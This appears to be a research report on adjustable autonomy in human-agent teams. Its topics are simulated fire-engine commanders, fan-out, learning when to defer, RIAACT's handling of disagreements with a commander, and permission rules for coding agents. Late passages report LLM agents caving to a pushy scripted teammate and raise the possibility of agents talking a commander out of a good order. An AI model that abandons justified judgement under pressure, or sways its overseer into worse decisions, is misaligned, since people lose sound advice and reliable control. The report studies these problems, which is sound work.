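A trial with four engines is little help in estimating the right-hand side for a team of ten, because it doesn't show where AG_H levels off. Suppose two commanders can each easily direct four engines and make decisions worth 1.5 times the agents'. Both score 6 points in the trial, while the agents score 4. But if one commander can direct at most 5 engines and the other 12, the agents overtake the first when the team grows beyond 7 engines, and the second only when it grows beyond 18. The department would have to test both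 commanders with a larger team to tell them apart.

It could then estimate AG_H from each commander's orders, as the researchers did for their volunteers. Schurr and colleagues acknowledge that this measure assumes A_T uses all the engines effectively. If the agents keep revising their decisions, they make more assignments than they need, and a commander who gives a few well-chosen orders will appear to direct fewer engines than she does.

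The order counts from the experiment suggest that AG_H does level off. When the team grew from 4 engines to 10, an increase of 150 percent, the volunteers' orders under H increased by only 69, 30 and 30 percent. If the agents made about as many assignments per engine at both team sizes, AG_H increased by the same percentages.

### Fan-out and neglect time

Researchers who study remotely operated robots estimate a person's limit differently. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* defines fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate at once. This number depends on how long a robot can work unattended and how long the person needs to get it going again.

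Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define these two times precisely. Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long, on average, she must then spend with it to restore its performance to its peak. The formula is

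fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a fire engine can work unattended for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the commander's time. While it works, she can attend to five other engines for 20 seconds each, so her fan-out is 100 / 20 + 1 = 6.

A department could use this figure as the limit on AG_H. Suppose again that each assignment the commander makes is worth 1.5 points and each one the agents make is worth 1 point.

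| Engines in the team | A_T | H |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

H outperforms A_T with 4 engines, ties with it at 9 and does worse at 10. The commander does no worse with 10 engines than with 6, but she has no time for the other four, so they stand idle.

Fan-out is attractive because researchers can estimate it from experiments with a single robot. Crandall and colleagues give the operator a second task to do at the same time and measure how the robot's performance changes while she attends to the robot and while she doesn't. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure fan-out directly. One is to add robots until the team stops improving, which gives a realistic figure but takes many trials. The other is to give the operator more robots than she can handle and count at regular intervals how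 many are performing acceptably.

Fan-out also depends on the performance standard the designer sets. If the standard is higher, the commander has to return to the engines sooner. Cutting the neglect time in the illustration from 100 seconds to 40 would reduce her fan-out from 6 to 3. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can also increase neglect time by slowing a robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. The operator could handle more robots, but they might get less done. Trust also affects fan-out, because an operator who distrusts a robot will step in before it needs help.

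Published figures vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found a plateau at about 8 simulated robots in a search task but no plateau in some other tasks. In the search-and-rescue task of *Plan or not* (2014), a robot that could plan its own actions took up about 43 percent of the operator's time (a fan-out of 2.30), while one that could not took up about 60 percent (a fan-out of 1.66).

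Designers still use fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to choose how many drones to include. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. About half of those occasions were take-offs after charging, which took 5 seconds. The rest required the operator to replan a route, which took 51 seconds, or fly the drone by hand, which took 38 seconds. These figures give a fan-out of between 9 and 12 drones.

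*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that giving several robots one command can increase fan-out considerably. If one 20-second order directs four fire engines, each engine needs only 5 seconds of the commander's time, and the formula gives a fan-out of 21 engines instead of 6. This works only if the engines can divide the work among themselves.

### Why fan-out can be too optimistic

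The formula uses averages, but requests for help arrive at irregular intervals. In the illustration with six engines, the commander can attend to each engine exactly when it needs her if every engine works for exactly 100 seconds and then needs her for exactly 20. If these times instead vary randomly around those averages (following exponential distributions), a standard queueing calculation shows that an engine that needs her waits about 28 seconds on average. More than one of the six engines is waiting on average, even though she has nothing to do 19 percent of the time.

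*Reverse to Advance* (2026) contains a similar caution about robots that learn to handle objects. In one test-tube task, a robot worked for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. Ten such robots would keep one operator busy for 31 percent of her time, but that average doesn't show how many might call her at once or how long they would wait. The paper suggests staggering the robots' work so that fewer need help at the same time, but it reports no test with several robots.

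When several robots are waiting, the operator must also choose which to help first. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) studies this choice on a simulated farm, where one supervisor leaves the control centre to help weeding robots that have failed to navigate. Under a simple rule, she goes to whichever robot offers the highest immediate reward, but that may take her far from the robots that will need her next. Neglect time and interaction time alone do not account for this, because her travel time to a robot depends on which one she has just left.

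Teams whose members differ need another check. Crandall and colleagues consider a team feasible only if each robot can work unattended for long enough to let the person deal with all the others. Suppose an operator has two excavators, each of which can work alone for 200 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, and a camera robot that can work alone for 40 seconds and then needs 5. Together they would take up only about 37 percent of her time. But if both excavators need her just after she has left the camera robot, the camera robot will go 60 seconds without attention and its performance will fall below the threshold, so the team fails the test.

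Crandall and colleagues' upper limit also applies only to independent robots. Two robots are independent if neither can do the other's job and neither's performance depends on the other's. Fire engines meet neither condition, because engine 6 can take over engine 3's fire, and an engine that sprays water may be useless until a teammate has finished looking for civilians. A commander may need longer to give an order that accounts for these links than to steer a single engine, so her limit could be lower than the formula gives.

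Olsen and Goodrich identify other reasons why a team might fall short of its theoretical fan-out. Extra robots may not help with the task, as when six robots look for two targets or crowd together at a narrow starting point. The operator also has to remember what each robot is doing and what it can do, so each robot tends to take more effort to deal with as the team grows. In the illustration, if her interaction time rose from 20 seconds to 25 when she had six engines, her fan-out would fall to 5.

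### When the quality of decisions changes

All these predictions become unreliable if EQ_H changes with the size of the team. Schurr and colleagues assumed it stays constant when they drew their graphs, but the volunteers' drop at 6 engines contradicted that assumption.

The agents can undo the commander's orders under A_T H but not under H, so the suggested trial would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that in a trial of H with four engines, she scores 6 points and the agents alone score 4. The department decides to use A_T H with six engines, expecting 9 points against 6 for A_T. But with six engines, she and the agents often reassign each other's engines, and the average assignment is worth 0.9 points instead of 1.5. The team scores 5.4 points, less than the 6 the agents would have scored alone.

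A department that plans to use A_T H should therefore include it in the trial. Testing two team sizes may still not be enough, because the scores of volunteers 2 and 3 dropped at 6 engines, and a straight line between their scores at 4 and 10 would not have shown that.

The team can also look for signs of trouble while it fights the fires, such as fewer engines at each fire or unusually frequent changes of task. The agents can count both as they work, and these signs may be the best evidence available before the fires are out, because the agents cannot know how many buildings a different strategy would have saved. The team would need earlier trials to set a threshold for either sign, because engines may have good reasons to change tasks often when a fire is spreading fast.

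### Learning how much autonomy to use

The equations require someone to measure the commander beforehand. An agent can instead start with a rough estimate and improve it with each decision. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2020) presents this approach. The agent can operate at several levels of autonomy, and it learns which to use from the reactions of a human authority.

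The agent plans in much the same way as Friday, the office assistant, using a model of states, actions and costs, but the level of autonomy is part of its plan. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) repeats the formal definition, in which each state combines a situation with the current level of autonomy, and each action combines something the agent can do with the level at which it does it. So "open the door after getting approval" and "open the door unsupervised" are different actions. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, but it may never use a level that its autonomy profile forbids for that action in that situation.

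An agent can learn from a person's feedback when to stop asking for approval. Suppose it loses 3 points whenever it asks and 30 points whenever it acts alone and the person has to overrule it. It should stop asking once the chance of being overruled is below 10 percent. It can estimate that chance by dividing the number of refusals plus one by the number of answers plus two. After eight approvals and no refusals, the estimate is exactly 10 percent. After a ninth approval it falls to 9.1 percent, and the agent can act alone.

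The agent needs those answers separately for each kind of situation. Nine approvals for house fires are little evidence of what the person would approve for chemical fires, and an agent that distinguished 200 kinds of situation would need at least 1,800 answers before it could stop asking altogether. A coarser description would reduce the number, but then the agent might treat a warehouse full of solvents like any other warehouse. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* proposes using the person's feedback to identify features missing from the agent's description. For example, if the commander approves most warehouse assignments but rejects a few, the agent can look for what the rejected ones have in common.

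In 2020, Basich and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the agent will eventually settle on the best level of autonomy for each situation, whatever it first believed about the person's feedback. A rule called gated exploration lets the agent try new levels safely in the presence of the human authority. In experiments, the agent learned quickly in almost all situations. They left tests with people and a real autonomous vehicle for future work.

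However, an agent that learns from approval learns what the person will accept, which may differ from what saves the most buildings. If a commander regularly overrules good assignments, the agent will learn to ask her more often. DEFACTO's comparison of H with A_T measures results, so it would show that her involvement was doing harm. A competence-aware system also chooses for only one agent. To apply it to a team, designers would have to treat the team as a single agent and add the number of engines and the commander's workload to the description of every situation, which would multiply the feedback the system needs.

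### Learning whom to ask

Learning to defer is a related method for cases in which several people could decide. The software learns from past cases both how to make a decision and when to pass it to someone else. For each new case, it estimates how likely it and each person are to be right, subtracts a penalty for using a person's time, and assigns the decision to whichever has the highest score.

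Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking anyone is charged at 5 points. The software estimates these chances of a correct decision:

| Type of fire | Agent | Commander | Hazardous-materials officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 85% | 88% | 80% |
| Chemical store | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The agent should decide what to do about the house fire, because that option scores 85 points, compared with 83 for the commander and 75 for the officer. The officer should decide about the chemical store, because that option scores 85 points, compared with 65 for the commander and 50 for the agent. A single figure for EQ_H would hide the difference, and a rule that always asked the highest-ranking person would choose the wrong person.

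To learn these chances, the software needs records of what each person decided in similar cases and whether the decision was right. Such records are easy to collect for medical scans or hotel reviews, because several people can judge the same case. With a real fire, nobody can observe what would have happened if a different person had sent the engines. The department could have everyone make decisions about the same simulated fires, but the results would be only as accurate as the simulator.

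In its basic form, learning to defer handles each case separately, so if 15 chemical fires broke out, it would send all 15 to the officer at once. A designer can prevent this by increasing the penalty for asking as the queue grows. In the example, asking the officer about a chemical store raises the value of the decision by 40 points before the penalty is subtracted. If the penalty rises above 40, the agent makes the decision itself, even though the officer is much more likely to be right.

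The comparison could treat a team as one party, so that the software chooses, for each fire, between the commander's judgement and an assignment made jointly by all the agents. This would be close to choosing between H and A_T, but the records would need to cover teams of different sizes, because a commander's accuracy when she handles five fires an hour is a poor guide to her accuracy when she handles thirty.

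### Learning for the whole team

The recent methods that choose for a whole team need different information. ATA-HRL, the task-allocation method, learns by trying many allocations, so it needs a simulator or long experience with the same kind of team. Wang and colleagues' method for sharing one person's time needs estimates of how long each task can wait and how likely each agent is to find the answer by itself. It assumes that the person is always right, so it can account for her limited time but not for a decline in the quality of her decisions. Neither method starts by measuring whether a particular person improves on the team's own decisions, as DEFACTO's trial does.

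A team could also learn which strategy is best by trying them all, but this takes many runs. Suppose the number of buildings saved has a standard deviation of 30 between runs, and the department wants to detect a difference of 20 buildings between two strategies. It would need about 35 runs of each strategy for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing H, AH and A_T H with three team sizes would take 315 runs, or nearly 79 hours for each commander at 15 minutes a run.

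The equations and fan-out can reduce the number of runs needed by identifying which team sizes to test. If they predict that a commander will easily beat the agents with 4 engines and tie with them at 9, the department can spend most of its runs on teams of 8 to 10, where a small error in the estimates would change the choice. It should also save some runs for teams of about 6 under A_T H, because the equations have no term for conflicting orders.

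## What should the team do when it disagrees with the person and time is short?

None of the strategies so far covers what the agents should do when the commander's answer looks wrong. Suppose she orders engine 6 to cross a collapsed bridge to reach a hospital fire. Engine 3 passed the bridge two minutes ago, so its agent knows about the collapse, but her map doesn't show it. The team could follow the order and lose the hospital. It could ignore the order, which would be a mistake whenever she knows something the agents don't. Or it could tell her about the bridge, but the fire will spread while they discuss it.

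Schurr and colleagues designed RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time) for teams that disagree with a person when time is short, presenting it in a short paper in 2008 and extending it in a fuller one in 2009. An inconsistency is a disagreement between the person's decision and the one the agents would make. Friday, the office assistant, planned as if every answer from its user were correct, but a RIAACT team can spend time settling a disagreement when it calculates that enough time remains to make the attempt worthwhile.

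### States and actions

RIAACT follows a single team decision through seven states.

| State | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have autonomy | Aa | The agent team holds the decision |
| Human has autonomy | Ha | The person holds the decision |
| Agent decision, consistent | Adc | The agents have decided and the person agrees |
| Agent decision, inconsistent | Adi | The agents have decided and the person disagrees |
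| Human decision, consistent | Hdc | The person has decided and the agents have no objection |
| Human decision, inconsistent | Hdi | The person has decided and the agents expect the result to be much worse for the team |
| Finished | Finish | The team has carried out the decision |

The agents object to a human decision only if they expect it to cause a substantial loss. They treat any other decision as consistent, even one they know too little to judge. If no engine had passed the bridge, they would have treated the commander's order as consistent, though it would have been just as wrong.

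Four actions move the decision between states. Transfer passes it between the team and the person. Decide produces a decision, which may be consistent or inconsistent. Resolve tries to make an inconsistent decision consistent. Execute carries the decision out, and the team gets a reward only if execution finishes before a deadline. The 2009 paper added a fifth action, interrupt, which stops another action before it is complete.

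In the bridge example, the decision starts in Aa, the team transfers it to the commander (Ha), and she orders engine 6 over the bridge (Hdi). The team can then execute the order or try to resolve the disagreement. If she picks another route after hearing about the bridge, the decision moves to Hdc and engine 6 sets off.

Two features of this design matter for the commander's authority. If she takes too long, the team can transfer the decision back to itself, a step that DEFACTO's tested strategies lacked. Once she has given an order, however, the agents can only object to it or carry it out. They cannot substitute their own decision. (Whether agents should ever be able to refuse an order is a separate question.)

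RIAACT leaves open how to settle a disagreement. The agents might send a photograph of the bridge, or the commander might explain that army engineers have just repaired it. The planner needs only estimates of how long such an exchange is likely to take and how much it will improve the decision.

### One objection from the whole team

If all the engines' agents learned of the collapsed bridge, they might all object at once, and the commander would have to read the same warning repeatedly. RIAACT prevents this by treating the policy as a joint plan. One agent computes the policy and sends it to its teammates, and they all commit to it.

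When an agent detects an inconsistency, it asks the team to commit jointly to resolving it. The others then know that an objection is under way and don't start their own. If an agent learns that the team has settled the disagreement, or can no longer settle it, it tells the rest, and they all move to the next step of the plan together.

RIAACT also keeps the calculation manageable by planning for one decision held by one team and leaving the messages between agents to the coordination software. Planning separately for every agent, while allowing for what each of the others might know and do, quickly becomes impractical as a team grows. But like Friday's planner, RIAACT treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for several disputes competing for the commander's time.

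### Why time needs a curve

Friday's planner divided time into steps, which forces a trade-off between accurate timing and the number of states when seconds matter. Suppose the team should take a decision back from a commander who hasn't responded 3.6 seconds before the deadline. With two-second steps, the planner can act only 4 or 2 seconds before the deadline, which is too early or too late. Steps of a tenth of a second would be accurate enough, but the planner would need a separate copy of each state for each step. Over 20 seconds, RIAACT's seven states would become 1,400.

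Boyan and Littman's *Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs* (2000) addresses this problem with a model that keeps the short list of states and gives each state a curve showing the expected reward from it at every possible time. Each available action also has a curve, and the best action at any moment is the one whose curve is highest.

In one of their examples, a commuter meets heavy traffic on the highway and can either drive all the way to work or turn off to catch a train. The train is the better choice when one is leaving soon and she still has time to catch it. The better choice changes several times during the morning, and her plan changes each time.

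The planner builds the curves by working backwards. In a simpler commute, arriving at work is worth 1 point until 11 a.m., then steadily less until it is worth zero at noon. If the last stretch of road always takes an hour, the curve for the start of that stretch is the same curve moved an hour earlier. If the drive may take either one hour or two, the planner averages a copy moved one hour earlier and a copy moved two hours earlier, weighting each by the probability of that drive time.

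Using curves instead of time steps can greatly reduce computation. To schedule a night's telescope viewing among 100 targets, Boyan and Littman needed 101 states with curves and 131,300 with time steps, and the computation took 17.9 seconds instead of 154.1. On the much smaller commuting problem, time steps were slightly faster, at 0.1 seconds against 0.2.

Their exact method works only if each action's duration takes one of a limited set of values. RIAACT builds on a later method called CPH, from Marecki, Koenig and Tambe's *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources* (2007). CPH approximates each duration with a chain of steps whose lengths follow exponential distributions.

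### Stopping a discussion that takes too long

In a time-dependent MDP, the team chooses an action when it enters a state and is committed to it until the action ends. This suits a train journey better than an argument, because a team that has begun to discuss the bridge should be able to stop the discussion and use its last few seconds to carry out the order.

To stop at the right moment, the team would normally have to track both how long the discussion has lasted and how much time remains. If discussions usually take about nine seconds, one that has already lasted eight is more likely to end in the next second than one that has just begun. Each state would then need two time variables, so its curve would become a surface.

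With the chain of exponential steps, the planner no longer needs the second clock. An exponential step is equally likely to end in the next second no matter how long it has lasted, so the planner can ignore the time already spent in it. Three such steps averaging three seconds each take nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 seconds, which is close to the resolve time in the researchers' example (mean 9 seconds, standard deviation 5). The planner records which step the discussion has reached and can compare the value of continuing with the value of interrupting at any time. The steps are a mathematical device and need not match stages in the real conversation.

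### The researchers' worked case

Schurr and colleagues worked through a decision about how to divide a team of fire engines among fires that could destroy ten buildings. In the 2009 version, the rewards, measured in buildings saved, are as follows.

| Who decides | The other side agrees | The other side disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6 | 5 |
| Commander | 10 | 7.5 |

The 2008 paper assigns a value of 6 instead of 10 to a commander's decision that the agents accept. This looks like a mistake, because her decision would then be worth less once the agents agreed with it, and resolving a disagreement with her would never be worthwhile.

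Either side's decision has a 50 percent chance of being consistent. The agents decide in half a second on average, and transferring or executing a decision takes the same time. The commander needs about 3 seconds to decide, with a standard deviation of 1 second. The time to resolve a disagreement is normally distributed, with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5.

If the commander holds the decision, she should keep it while more than 3.6 seconds remain, and then the team should take it back. When no one tries to resolve disagreements, her decisions are worth 8.75 buildings on average and the agents' 5.5, so the team should wait for her until the risk of missing the deadline cancels that advantage. A rough calculation from the same figures puts that point at about 3.8 seconds, close to the published 3.6. If the agents hold the decision at first, they should pass it to her only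 if more than 3.9 seconds remain, because the transfer takes time.

Suppose the commander disagrees with the agents' decision. Executing it is worth 5 buildings, and resolving the disagreement first would make it worth 6. If the team can't interrupt the discussion, it risks all 5 buildings to gain one more, so it should start only if the chance of finishing in time is at least 5/6, or 83 percent. The researchers calculated that the team should start a discussion only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

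If the team can interrupt a discussion with the commander, 5.2 seconds are enough to make starting one worthwhile. A discussion started with that much time left has only about a one in five chance of ending in time. If the team couldn't stop it, starting it would be worth about 1.2 buildings, far less than the 5 from acting at once. Interrupting lets the team talk briefly and still carry out the original decision if the commander hasn't settled the matter.

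Being able to interrupt therefore shortens the time needed for an objection by almost ten seconds. This assumes the interruption is quick and harmless. A commander who is halfway through explaining her reasons may not notice the interruption and may keep giving instructions for a plan that the engines have dropped.

No real commander could allocate engines in three seconds, but the example works the same way over longer times. If every duration were 60 times as long, the thresholds would be too, and she would have until 3.6 minutes before the deadline.

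### Tests with a simulated commander

The researchers ran RIAACT in DEFACTO with a team of 6 agents, the same team size at which two of the earlier volunteers had done badly. A simulated commander gave an order that the agents believed was wrong, and RIAACT determined whether to discuss the order or execute it. The researchers compared RIAACT with two fixed rules, always accepting the order and always rejecting it, and averaged the results of 50 runs for each condition.

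In their 2008 tests, Schurr and colleagues varied how long a discussion took. The agents' objection was useful half the time, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. The right-hand column is an added calculation of how often the discussion would end in time.

| Time to resolve (mean, standard deviation) | Chance of resolving within 8.7 seconds |
|---|---|
| 3, 1 | nearly 100% |
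| 6, 4 | about 75% |
| 9, 5 | about 48% |
| 12, 6 | about 29% |
| 12, 2 | about 5% |

RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule in these tests. Its advantage shrank as discussions grew longer and was smallest in the last condition, where the reported difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

RIAACT beat the rule of always accepting even when discussions were slow, which is puzzling. The 2008 version had no interrupt action, so with rewards of 7.5 for a disputed order and 10 for an agreed one, the team should have begun a discussion only if it had at least a 75 percent chance of finishing in time. The chance was far lower in the three slowest conditions, so the best plan would have been to execute the order immediately. The rule of always accepting does the same, so RIAACT should have tied with it. The rewards inside the fire simulation may have differed from those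 in the worked case, but the paper doesn't explain the difference in results.

In one condition in the 2009 paper, RIAACT did worse than a fixed rule. Objections were useful only 30 percent of the time, and the time needed to resolve them followed a Normal(9,5) distribution. If most objections are mistaken, the order was usually right and discussing it mostly wastes time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that settling a justified objection saves 5 more buildings, that the team settles 40 percent of justified objections in time, and that the delay from raising an objection always loses 0.8 buildings. If half of the team's objections are justified, raising one saves 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1 building on average, slightly more than the delay loses. If only 30 percent are justified, the average saving falls to 0.6 buildings and the team should not raise them. The team breaks even when 40 percent of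 its objections are justified.

A team therefore needs a realistic estimate of how often it is right when it objects. RIAACT, as the researchers describe it, includes this estimate only through the rewards, so a designer who believes that agreement is always worth 10 buildings has built in the assumption that objecting helps.

### What a simulated person can show

Schurr and colleagues used a simulated commander so that they could repeat the experiment often enough for statistical tests. They chose how long the commander took to settle a disagreement (nine seconds) and what share of the agents' objections were useful (half), so the tests can't show that either number would hold with a real commander.

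The experiments show that, given those numbers, a planner can gain from raising only some objections. In one condition, lowering the assumed usefulness of objections from 50 to 30 percent reversed the result, so a fire department should measure that number before it relies on the method.

The biggest untested assumption is that resolving a disagreement leads to a better decision. A commander in a hurry might give in to a mistaken objection to end the discussion. RIAACT would move the decision from Hdi to Hdc and count it as an improvement, even though the team had talked her out of a good order.

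Researchers can check a simulated person against real ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, studied software that plans trips and purchases for a simulated user. They then asked 20 people to each judge six of the same travel choices. Most participants agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they were split in the other. The simulated user matched 76 percent of individual choices, the highest score possible for any single answer per scenario, because the participants also disagreed with one another.

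A similar check for RIAACT would record how long incident commanders take to respond to an objection, how often they change their minds, and whether the new order is better. Observers could collect the first two during ordinary training exercises. To find out whether the new order is better, the department would have to run the same simulated fire twice, once with each order.

### When people reject the agents' plans

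People can also disagree with the software and reject a plan it proposes. The software can compute another plan, but people may reject that one too, and a change for one person can disrupt the plans of everyone who had already accepted.

*Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* (Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2015) describes a planner that prepares for the possibility that people will reject its plans. In the paper's scenario, eight emergency responders face 17 tasks in an area where a radioactive cloud is spreading. Each task needs two people with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter to rescue a victim. In earlier trials, people had rejected plans that would have split up an existing team or sent them to join someone far away.

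The planner estimates how likely each group of responders is to reject a proposed set of assignments. It allows each person a limited number of rejections per decision, three in the simulations, and subtracts a point for each round in which anyone rejects. It also tracks each person's rejections so far, which multiplies the number of states. The paper gives this increase as a factor of 3⁸, or 6,561, but each of the eight people can have zero, one, two or three rejections, so the factor is 4⁸, or 65,536.

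To cope with this, the planner works in two passes. It first finds good plans assuming nobody will refuse. It then returns to each point in those plans, works out what to propose if some people refuse, and lowers the value of assignments people are likely to turn down. In 1,000 simulated runs per method, this approach scored at least 28 points more (out of a maximum of 170) than replanning after each rejection.

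The researchers also tried both methods with people, in one 30-minute exercise per method. The eight participants who used plain replanning rejected plans eight times and completed 75 percent of the tasks in 19 minutes. Another eight participants used the two-pass planner, rejected no plans, and completed 80 percent in 17 minutes. With one group per method, the difference could easily be due to who was in each group, and the researchers say these pilots were not meant to be statistically conclusive.

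A planner that avoids rejection could fail to propose a necessary but unpopular plan. The scoring partly guards against this, because a completed task earns 10 points and a round of rejections loses only 1. But the model also assumes that the situation doesn't change while people object and the planner tries again. That assumption may have been acceptable in the researchers' exercise, because they found that people settled their rejections in a limited time. In a fast fire, the planner would also need to handle time as RIAACT does.

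People also reject plans because they never told the software what they would accept, often because they don't know until they see the options. The commander may demand three engines at the hospital, then accept two if one can arrive four minutes sooner. When Zhang and colleagues added one such trade-off to a request, the same planner found an acceptable plan up to 4.6 times as often. But the agents they tested rarely discovered these trade-offs. The agents' revised requests allowed at most 32 percent of the plans that the user would have accepted, compared with more than 52 percent when the researchers added the right trade-off themselves.

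Showing people actual plans worked better than asking what they preferred. With the same number of exchanges, it added 9.7 points out of 100 to a score that combined how many acceptable plans the request allowed with how few unacceptable ones it allowed. This suggests that when a fire team objects, it should offer an alternative. If it asks, "The bridge is down. Send engine 6 by the tunnel, four minutes longer?", the commander only has to answer yes or no. But the travellers and shoppers in the study had up to ten exchanges and weren't handling an emergency, while a commander may have time for only one exchange.

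The team can also discuss likely disagreements with the person before time is short. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a system that lets the user edit the agent's plan before it starts work. This is meant to let people contribute their knowledge early and then watch the agent less closely. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of planning with spreadsheet agents, describes earlier evidence on such planning stages as mixed. They can make a task clearer and easier to steer, but they add mental effort. Before a fire, a commander could settle general questions, such as whether to protect a hospital before a row of houses, but she couldn't know which bridge would collapse.

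### When several agents face one person

RIAACT gives the commander one objection on behalf of the team. A designer could also have it tell her that all six agents agree with the objection, but the evidence is divided on whether that would help her.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with advice from two AI systems. When people revised their answers, the systems agreed 55 percent of the time, and in those cases the revised answers were always right. When the systems disagreed, people faced harder choices and relied too little on good advice. By contrast, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that unanimous advice from a panel of AIs put strong pressure on people to conform and led them to rely on it too much. Including a minority opinion reduced the pressure.

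Agreement among agents is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. If three independent agents are each right 70 percent of the time about a yes-or-no question, they will be right about 93 percent of the time when all three agree. If they run the same software on the same report from engine 3, they will still be right only 70 percent of the time. A useful objection to the commander would therefore include the number of engines that observed the bridge directly.

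A team could also assign one agent to argue against whatever the group is about to do. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate challenged groups that were predicting risks. Under the right conditions, the groups examined the information more carefully and made better decisions. But routine challenges take time even when nobody has found a problem, and a commander who hears one after every order may start ignoring them.

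The right response also depends on the kind of disagreement. According to Mirsky and colleagues, uncertainty about a fact calls for finding out more, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. They criticise systems that allow a fixed number of rounds of debate, because the number is unrelated to whether the conversation has achieved its purpose. RIAACT's stopping rule is better because it weighs the value of more discussion against the time left. Its basic version uses the same resolve action for every kind of disagreement, but Schurr and colleagues allow a designer to split the inconsistent states into subtypes with different rewards. If the subtypes also had different resolve times, a team with nine seconds left could report the collapsed bridge and leave a dispute about priorities for later.

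All of this assumes that the agents will stick to a justified objection, which agents built on language models often fail to do. In *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (2025), outright rejections of a partner's proposal made up only 0.1 percent of the agents' actions, although the agents sometimes made a counterproposal instead.

Stronger models still have this problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams with a teammate scripted to cause trouble. In one set of tests, this teammate pushed for its own way of dividing something and threatened to leave. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked about the teammate's needs in 99 percent of runs but accepted its weaker offer in 81 percent. They fully passed only 14 percent of these tests, although most of their agreements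 preserved much of the value available to the two sides together.

The same models passed at least 93 percent of the tests in which a teammate pushed them towards something unsafe. A fire team built on them might therefore refuse if the commander ordered an engine onto a collapsing bridge, yet give way if she sent it to the less urgent of two fires. The teammates in the tests were scripted and generated no text of their own, so a real commander who argued back could get a different result. In RIAACT's terms, an agent that gives way makes an inconsistent decision consistent without improving it. The planner would then overestimate the value of discussion, this time because the agents, rather than the commander, abandoned good judgement to end the argument.

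## How do teams built on language models decide when to involve people?

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a program that runs commands. In a team of these agents, a lead agent usually divides the request into tasks, gives them to subagents and combines the results.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks such a team to add a refund button to her website. The lead might have one subagent change the database, another build the web page and a third test the result. The owner can take part at five points. She can approve the lead's plan, approve a single action such as changing the live database, answer a question such as how many days customers have to claim a refund, review the finished page, or interrupt a subagent that is editing the wrong file.

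In the simplest arrangement, subagents report only to the lead. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental alternative for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in which "teammates" message each other directly and share a list of tasks. A teammate that finishes one task can claim the next. The software prevents two from claiming the same task, much as DEFACTO's tokens stopped two fire engines from taking the same role. Some tasks cannot start until others are complete, so a teammate waiting for a person can hold up the rest.

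### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. The last column below, added for this report, compares this classification with the notation for transfer-of-control strategies.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Closest notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work, with help from the agent on request | H |
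| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks | A for some tasks, H for others |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | A or H, as the agent chooses |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and resolves problems the agent can't | AH |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | A |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in 2026 for classifying risk inside companies, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

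The "user" in this scheme can be another agent. In the refund example, the database subagent's user is the lead, so the subagent could consult its user constantly without any question reaching the shop owner. Working out how much a person is involved therefore requires knowing each agent's user as well as its level.

Feng and colleagues expect that a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or correct. They favour a mixture of levels, or many collaborators, but they report no experiment.

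They also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user begins to approve and reject its actions, then to advise it, and so on until it reaches that rate. This would identify the least human involvement the agent needs to reach that rate. It would not show whether a person would hurt the performance of a team that already succeeds, as some of DEFACTO's volunteers did.

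### Fixed permission rules

The simplest way to decide when to involve a person is to use a fixed list of actions that need approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and every command. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that usually contains only the current project and has no network access. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company lets it reach expected network addresses, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*.

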